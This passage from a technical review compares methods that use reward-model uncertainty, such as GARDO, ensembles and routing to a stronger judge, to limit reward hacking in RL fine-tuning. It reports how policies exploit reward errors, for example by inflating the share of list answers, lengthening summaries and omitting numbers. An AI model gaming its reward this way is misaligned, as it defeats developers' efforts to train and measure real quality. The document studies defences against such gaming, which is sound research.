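To find these images, GARDO compares the reward used in training with two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic scorer. For each of the three, it calculates the share of the batch that an image beats. The image's uncertainty is its share under the training reward minus its average share under the other two. For example, if the training reward measures legible text and an image beats 95% of the batch on it but only 20% and 30% on the other scores, its uncertainty is 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. If the other shares are 80% and 90%, its uncertainty is 0.10.

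Unlike the standard deviation of an ensemble, this measure is signed. It is high when the training reward ranks an image higher than the other two models do, and negative when the training reward ranks it lower. GARDO therefore doesn't penalize an image that the training reward seems to underrate.

The measure works less well when many images get the same reward, because ties don't count as wins. If 90% of a batch have perfect text, each of those images beats only 10% of the batch. Their uncertainties then differ only because the other two reward models rank them differently, so the gate selects the images those models rank lowest, which could include an unusual but good one. And if all three reward models overrate the same artifact, the gate won't detect it.

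GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with the current generator, so that the KL penalty doesn't keep the generator close to an outdated model. It multiplies each positive advantage by a measure of how different the image is from the others in its group, which encourages variety.

He et al. tested this on GenEval, whose prompts specify the number, color or position of objects. The table shows the results after 2,000 training steps. Learned reward models produced the scores in every column except GenEval and variety. One of these models, ImageReward, was also part of GARDO's gate.

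| Training | GenEval | ImageReward | PickScore | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 0.83 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.95 | 0.73 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 0.79 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Same, with a KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 0.97 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the variety factor | 0.95 | 0.90 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
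| GARDO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

GARDO reached the same GenEval score as unrestricted GRPO with much less damage on the other measures. However, PickScore and HPSv3, which the gate did not use, were slightly lower than before training, while an ordinary KL penalty raised both. He and colleagues' claim that GARDO prevents reward hacking without giving up anything is therefore too strong. Compared with the KL penalty, GARDO scored 14 points higher on GenEval but had somewhat worse general quality. CLIPScore, which measures how well an image fits its prompt and was also not used in the gate, rose from 28.2 to 29.4 under GARDO.

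The trade-off was smaller for legible text. After 600 steps, GARDO scored 0.92 on text, compared with 0.86 for the ordinary KL penalty. PickScore and HPSv3 were about the same as before training. Continuing to 1,400 steps raised the text score to 0.96 and lowered HPSv3 from 9.75 to 9.51.

Removing the division by the standard deviation, as Dr.GRPO does, recovered only a small part of the quality that GRPO lost. On GenEval, it raised HPSv3 from 6.73 to 6.91, compared with 9.70 for the original generator. He and colleagues blame the division for amplifying noise in nearly equal rewards, but that seems to matter much less here than the fact that GenEval measures only some of what makes an image good.

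He et al. also added the two other reward models' scores directly to the training reward, with a weight of 10% each. The text score then rose much more slowly than under GARDO, which uses the extra models to choose which images to penalize.

The main experiments always combine the selective penalty with the updated reference model, so it's unclear how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. A useful comparison would be to penalize a random 10% of images and keep everything else the same. If that worked as well, the benefit would come from a lighter penalty, not from finding unreliable rewards.

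He and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a preference model. They trained generators on prompts with one to nine objects, then asked for ten. The original generator drew the right number 1% of the time, GRPO without a KL penalty 28% and GARDO 38%. With a KL penalty on every image, GRPO did so 9% or 27% of the time, depending on the penalty's strength. GARDO therefore did more than preserve the original generator's behavior, although correct counting alone doesn't show that people would prefer its pictures.

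The main results use no human judges. The method also needs extra reward models that make different mistakes from the one used in training. He et al. leave its use on video an open question because of the resources it would require. SURE avoids the extra models by predicting the variance itself, but it then has no other model to help catch its reward model's confident mistakes.

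## Does trusting uncertain rewards less improve the result?

Methods that penalize or down-weight uncertain rewards all rely on the same three premises, and a method can fail if any one of them is false.

| Premise | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated uncertainty tracks reward error | Fresh judgments find more mistakes among uncertain scores than among confident ones | Mistakes are equally common at every level of uncertainty |
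| The errors that damage training are among the uncertain ones | A policy that exploits its reward produces outputs with high uncertainty | The policy exploits errors in confident scores |
| Ignoring uncertain rewards loses less than following them | The policy ends up better when training discounts those rewards | The discounted outputs are better than the ones that replace them |

Uncertainty can correlate with reward error on average and still miss the errors that most affect training, because training pushes the model toward high-scoring outputs instead of sampling errors at random.

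### Does uncertainty track error?

Relying less on uncertain rewards often improves the result on ordinary outputs. Xu and colleagues found this when they tested their method, which sends uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Their reward model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 6,766 preference pairs, reads two responses together and predicts the difference between their rewards. Its last layer works much like the Bayesian one described earlier, so a pair unlike the training data gets a higher uncertainty. They don't count a predicted difference near zero as uncertainty, because the pair may be truly ambiguous, in which case a stronger judge couldn't settle it.

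They replaced the reward model's most uncertain judgments with those of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of randomly chosen judgments. RM-Bench, the second benchmark below, uses differences in style to mislead reward models.

| Benchmark | Share of pairs sent to R1 | Accuracy, most uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
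|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RewardBench | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 11% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| RM-Bench | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Sending the most uncertain 9% of RewardBench pairs to R1 closed 38% of the gap between the reward model and R1, while sending random pairs closed 4%. The uncertainty estimate therefore helped identify pairs that R1 judged better than the reward model did.

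It also missed many errors. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests resistance to style bias, the reward model was right 44.9% of the time, worse than chance. Sending 44% of all pairs in the benchmark to R1 raised this to 65.3%, but R1 alone reached 78.9%. The 14-point gap comes from pairs that the reward model scored with low uncertainty.

Other estimators have done worse. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in a 2022 study that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error (cited in Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*). All these tests use fixed sets of outputs, and the relationship between uncertainty and error can weaken once the policy starts to change.

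### Errors that every reward model shares

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested whether an ensemble protects a policy from its reward models' errors. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. A pretrain ensemble combines five reward models with different pretraining seeds, while the members of a fine-tune ensemble share one pretrained model.

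The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of about a percentage point or less. Their scores varied much more on outputs chosen to score well. When a 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its picks 2.21 points higher than a single random summary. Models that shared its pretraining scored the same picks 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining scored them only 1.68 points higher, so part of the apparent gain was specific to the model that picked them.

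Eisenstein and colleagues next trained policies on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's Helpful dialogues. For each reward, the table gives the highest score a policy trained with it reached across several strengths of KL penalty. The scores come from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data.

| Task and reward-model size | Single model | Fine-tune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
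|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 220M | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| Helpful, 770M | 1.83 | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Helpful, 3B | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.65 | 2.69 |
| TL;DR, 220M | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TL;DR, 770M | 1.51 | 1.66 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| TL;DR, 3B | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 | 2.40 |

The pretrain ensembles beat the single model in every row, but subtracting the standard deviation changed their scores by less than 0.1 in either direction. Most of the benefit therefore came from averaging, which cancels errors the models don't share but doesn't trust uncertain outputs any less. Coste and colleagues found a clearer advantage for a disagreement penalty, but mainly when they flipped a quarter of the labels at random.

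The ensembles also failed to stop several exploits. In the Helpful data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training on the pretrain ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries on TL;DR doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Policies trained on the individual members drifted in the same directions, so disagreement among the members gave little warning.

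The evaluation may understate the problem, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preferences. When a PaLM 2 model that hadn't been trained on those preferences was the judge, the win rate fell in more cases as the policy moved further from its starting point.

Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why disagreement misses such errors. Suppose each of J reward models has an error made up of a shared part c and an independent part uⱼ of its own. Then

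variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(uⱼ) / J

expected disagreement = Var(uⱼ) · (J − 1) / J

The second line doesn't include the shared error. If the shared error and each model's own error both have a variance of 1, the average score of a five-model ensemble has an error variance of 1.2, and the expected disagreement is 0.8. In a second five-model ensemble, with no shared error and a variance of 4 for each model's own error, the average score has an error variance of only 0.8, but the expected disagreement is 3.2. A developer who trusts the ensemble with less disagreement would therefore choose the one whose average score has the larger error variance.

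A better calculation on the same scores can't fix this. If lists were two points worse than assumed, and every model overrated them by two points more, the scores would be the same. Finding the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab recommend two outside measures of quality that make unrelated mistakes, such as an exact checker and a separate judge, because random error in a single measure looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

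More diverse ensembles do help, as the advantage of different pretraining seeds shows. A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) indicates how much. Suppose one output is truly better by one point, and each judge's estimate of this difference has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. A single judge picks the better output 84% of the time. Averaging five judges raises this to 99% if their errors are independent, but only to 90% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would reach only 92%, so making the judges less alike helps more than adding similar ones.

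However, different seeds only reduce errors due to chance. All five members of a pretrain ensemble still learned from the same preference labels, and the diversified adapters that Zhai and colleagues trained share both their labels and their base model. For policies that reward their own answers, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) similarly pools the answers of several policies. This spreads the reward over more answers when the policies disagree, but a mistake they all make still gets a high reward.

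In their own tests on five judges from three model families, Afrin and Shihab also found that disagreement is a limited warning sign when a search covers more candidates. So the premise that harmful errors are uncertain seems right for errors that come from chance in training, but wrong for many of the biases a policy can exploit most easily.

### When the uncertain output is the better one

Even when uncertainty identifies unreliable rewards, discounting them may not raise average quality. Banerjee and colleagues scaled the KL penalty for each output by the variance of its reward, so uncertain rewards could move the policy less. For each of seven combinations of policy and reward source, they trained 80 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary KL penalty.

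The average true reward was statistically the same under both methods in all seven combinations. Trusting uncertain rewards less reduced the variance between training runs by a factor of 2.5 to 9, and fewer policies ended up worse than the reference policy. That share fell from 29% to 5% with GPT-2 as the policy and an ensemble as the reward, but only from 29% to 24% with Qwen2.5-0.5B and scores from Gemini 1.5 Flash.

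Six of the seven tests make the problem easier than it usually is. An AI judge gave each output a range of scores, training used a random score from that range, and the midpoint counted as the true reward. By design, the errors averaged to zero and no output was systematically overrated. The variance-scaled penalty may also have been much stronger than the ordinary one. In the published algorithm, a range 20 points wide gives a KL coefficient of 33, compared with 1 for ordinary training. A uniform penalty of the same average strength might also have narrowed the spread, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

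A small example shows what this caution can cost. Suppose a familiar answer and a novel one are equally likely under the reference policy. The familiar answer has a reward of 0 with a variance of 1. The novel answer has a reward of 1 with a variance of 4, because the reward model has seen nothing like it. An ordinary KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 leads to the novel answer 73% of the time. The variance-scaled penalty leads to it only 33% of the time, which is less than the reference policy's 50%. (A simpler formula in the paper gives 56%, but it omits a term that depends on the variance.)

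If the novel answer's reward is correct, the average true reward is 0.33 with the cautious penalty and 0.73 with the ordinary one. If the novel answer's true reward is −1, the averages are −0.33 and −0.73. The cautious penalty raises the expected true reward only if the second case is more likely than the first.

Random error alone is a reason to shrink an update but not to reverse it, as the derivation of UARM's reliability weight showed. A reversal only makes sense if most of the uncertain outputs with high scores are exploits. To check whether they are, a developer could have people compare a random sample of these outputs with the ones a more cautious reward would favor instead.

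*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) treats uncertainty as a reason to keep several kinds of output. Suppose two reward functions are equally plausible. One gives output A a reward of 1 and output B a reward of 0, the other does the reverse, and both give a bland output C a reward of 0.3. If each output is scored by the lower of its two rewards, A and B get 0, so the policy learns to produce C, although A and B are each worth 0.5 on average.

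Their method, ROSA, draws several outputs, picks one of the plausible reward functions at random and counts only the best output's reward. If the policy produces A and B equally often and draws two outputs, at least one is right 75% of the time. No policy can do better here, so ROSA preserves both answers.

This makes sense when a user or a later step can choose among several outputs, but it is riskier when one of the reward functions is wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that if each of m equally likely reward functions rewards a different output, the best policy produces each output with probability 1/m. If one of ten reward models rewards an exploit, the policy would keep producing it 10% of the time, while the minimum rule would suppress it as long as any other model scored it low.

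### Avoiding uncertain outputs or labeling them

The right response to uncertainty also depends on whether a developer can buy more labels. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists planning conservatively and collecting more real data as options for an uncertain agent.

Suppose a familiar answer is worth 0.5, and a novel one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −2. Without a label, the familiar answer is better, because the novel one is worth 0 on average. If an annotator first labels the novel answer with its true value, the developer can use that answer when it is good and the familiar one when it isn't. This raises the expected value from 0.5 to 1.25 (half of 2 plus half of 0.5), so the label is worth up to 0.75. If the novel answer is instead equally likely to be worth 4 or −4, its average is still 0, but the label is worth up to 1.75.

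Greater uncertainty is therefore a stronger reason to label an output, but not yet a reason to reinforce it. The two kinds of advice conflict only if the policy must produce an output often before anyone can learn about it. This was true in the four-room task described earlier, and *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives agents a similar bonus for exploring where an ensemble's predictions are poor. In language-model training, a developer can send a single sample to an annotator and discount its reward until the label arrives.

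Uncertainty isn't always a good guide to which labels to collect, though. Gleave and Irving found that choosing pairs by ensemble uncertainty did no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that their reward models were too similar because all of them started from the same pretrained model. People may also disagree about an uncertain pair, in which case another label adds little. Selecting only uncertain outputs would also miss the lists that every reward model overrated.

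A developer should therefore spend part of the labeling budget on random outputs from the current policy. If the policy uses an exploit in 5% of its outputs, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one example, though annotators still have to recognize it as a flaw.

### Other ways to spend the same budget

A stronger KL penalty needs no extra models, and it limits errors that no uncertainty estimate detects. It can help a lot when the reward model is weak. With a single 220-million-parameter reward model on the Helpful dialogues, Eisenstein and colleagues raised the penalty's coefficient from 0.025 to 0.1, and the policy's score rose from −0.35 to 1.43. With a 3-billion-parameter model on TL;DR, however, raising it from 0.01 to 0.03 lowered the score from 1.73 to 1.59. As in the experiments by Coste and colleagues, an ensemble also brought gains that tuning the KL penalty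 alone could not.

Zhai and colleagues argue that the KL penalty is also weakest where it is most needed. The penalty on a sampled output is proportional to log(π/π₀), which is small or negative if the policy rarely produces that output. A bad output that happens to get a high reward can therefore receive little or no penalty at first. This argument is only partly convincing, because the penalty grows if training makes the output more likely.

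A larger reward model can correct both confident and uncertain mistakes. Five 770-million-parameter models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, roughly comparable to one 3-billion-parameter model. In the table above, the pretrain ensemble of five did about as well as the larger model on Helpful (2.29 against 2.32) and better on TL;DR (2.04 against 1.73). When the reward models only ranked a policy's samples, the two options were within about a point of each other. Averaging can't supply an ability that all the members lack, and with smaller models, the larger single model was the better choice. One 770-million-parameter model scored 1.51 on TL;DR, while five 220-million-parameter models scored −0.34.

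This comparison matches only the approximate compute used for scoring. A pretrain ensemble also requires five pretraining runs, although Eisenstein and colleagues have released theirs. A developer who could afford those runs might instead train a much larger single model or buy more preference data.

Fresh labels on the policy's current outputs can correct errors that all the reward models share, as long as the annotators don't share them. This is a strong reason to buy labels when a policy has moved far from its training data. No comparison has yet given one group of developers a budget for annotation and another the same budget for extra reward models, then measured both policies with independent human judgments. Xu and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to human annotators and adding the new labels to the training data, but leave this to future work.

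A stronger AI judge is faster than people and can give new verdicts during training. In Xu and colleagues' policy experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct produced four responses to each of about 20,000 prompts. The reward model compared every pair of responses, but R1's verdicts replaced some of those comparisons. The resulting differences determined the advantages. Both benchmarks below use AI judges.

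| Pairs sent to R1 | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2 length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.5% | 22.31% |
| None | 28.1% | 25.40% |
| Most uncertain 6.6% | 28.9% | 26.28% |
| Most uncertain 18.3% | 29.8% | 26.45% |
| Random 6.4% | 26.5% | 25.70% |
| Random 17.5% | 28.5% | 25.98% |

Sending uncertain pairs to R1 did better than sending random ones, but the differences are small. Sending a random 6.4% of pairs even gave a lower Arena-Hard result than using the reward model alone, although R1 is the better judge. This could be due to chance or to the way the method converts verdicts to rewards. The method turns a clear verdict from R1 into a fixed, large reward difference (4.6 points if it treats the verdict as 99% certain, for example), so pairs judged by R1 can outweigh the others.

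Sending a pair to R1 can therefore increase the pair's influence on the policy, whereas a reliability weight would reduce it. The run without R1 already applies a mild weight of this kind, because the reward model divides each predicted difference by its uncertainty. At the thresholds tested, this shrinks the difference by about 17% to 31%. The results suggest that replacing an uncertain verdict works slightly better than mildly discounting it, but Xu and colleagues don't test a stronger discount or a pessimistic reward.

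They do compare the methods by time on RewardBench. Sending the most uncertain 24% of pairs to R1 took 540 seconds and gave 90.6% accuracy. Sending a random 43% took 541 seconds and gave 89.1%, so choosing pairs by uncertainty gave higher accuracy in the same time. The reward model alone took 107 seconds, so running five such models one after another would have taken about 540. An ensemble of five on the same pairs would have been a useful comparison, but it would still have favored R1 because R1 ran on separate hardware that the timings don't fully account for.
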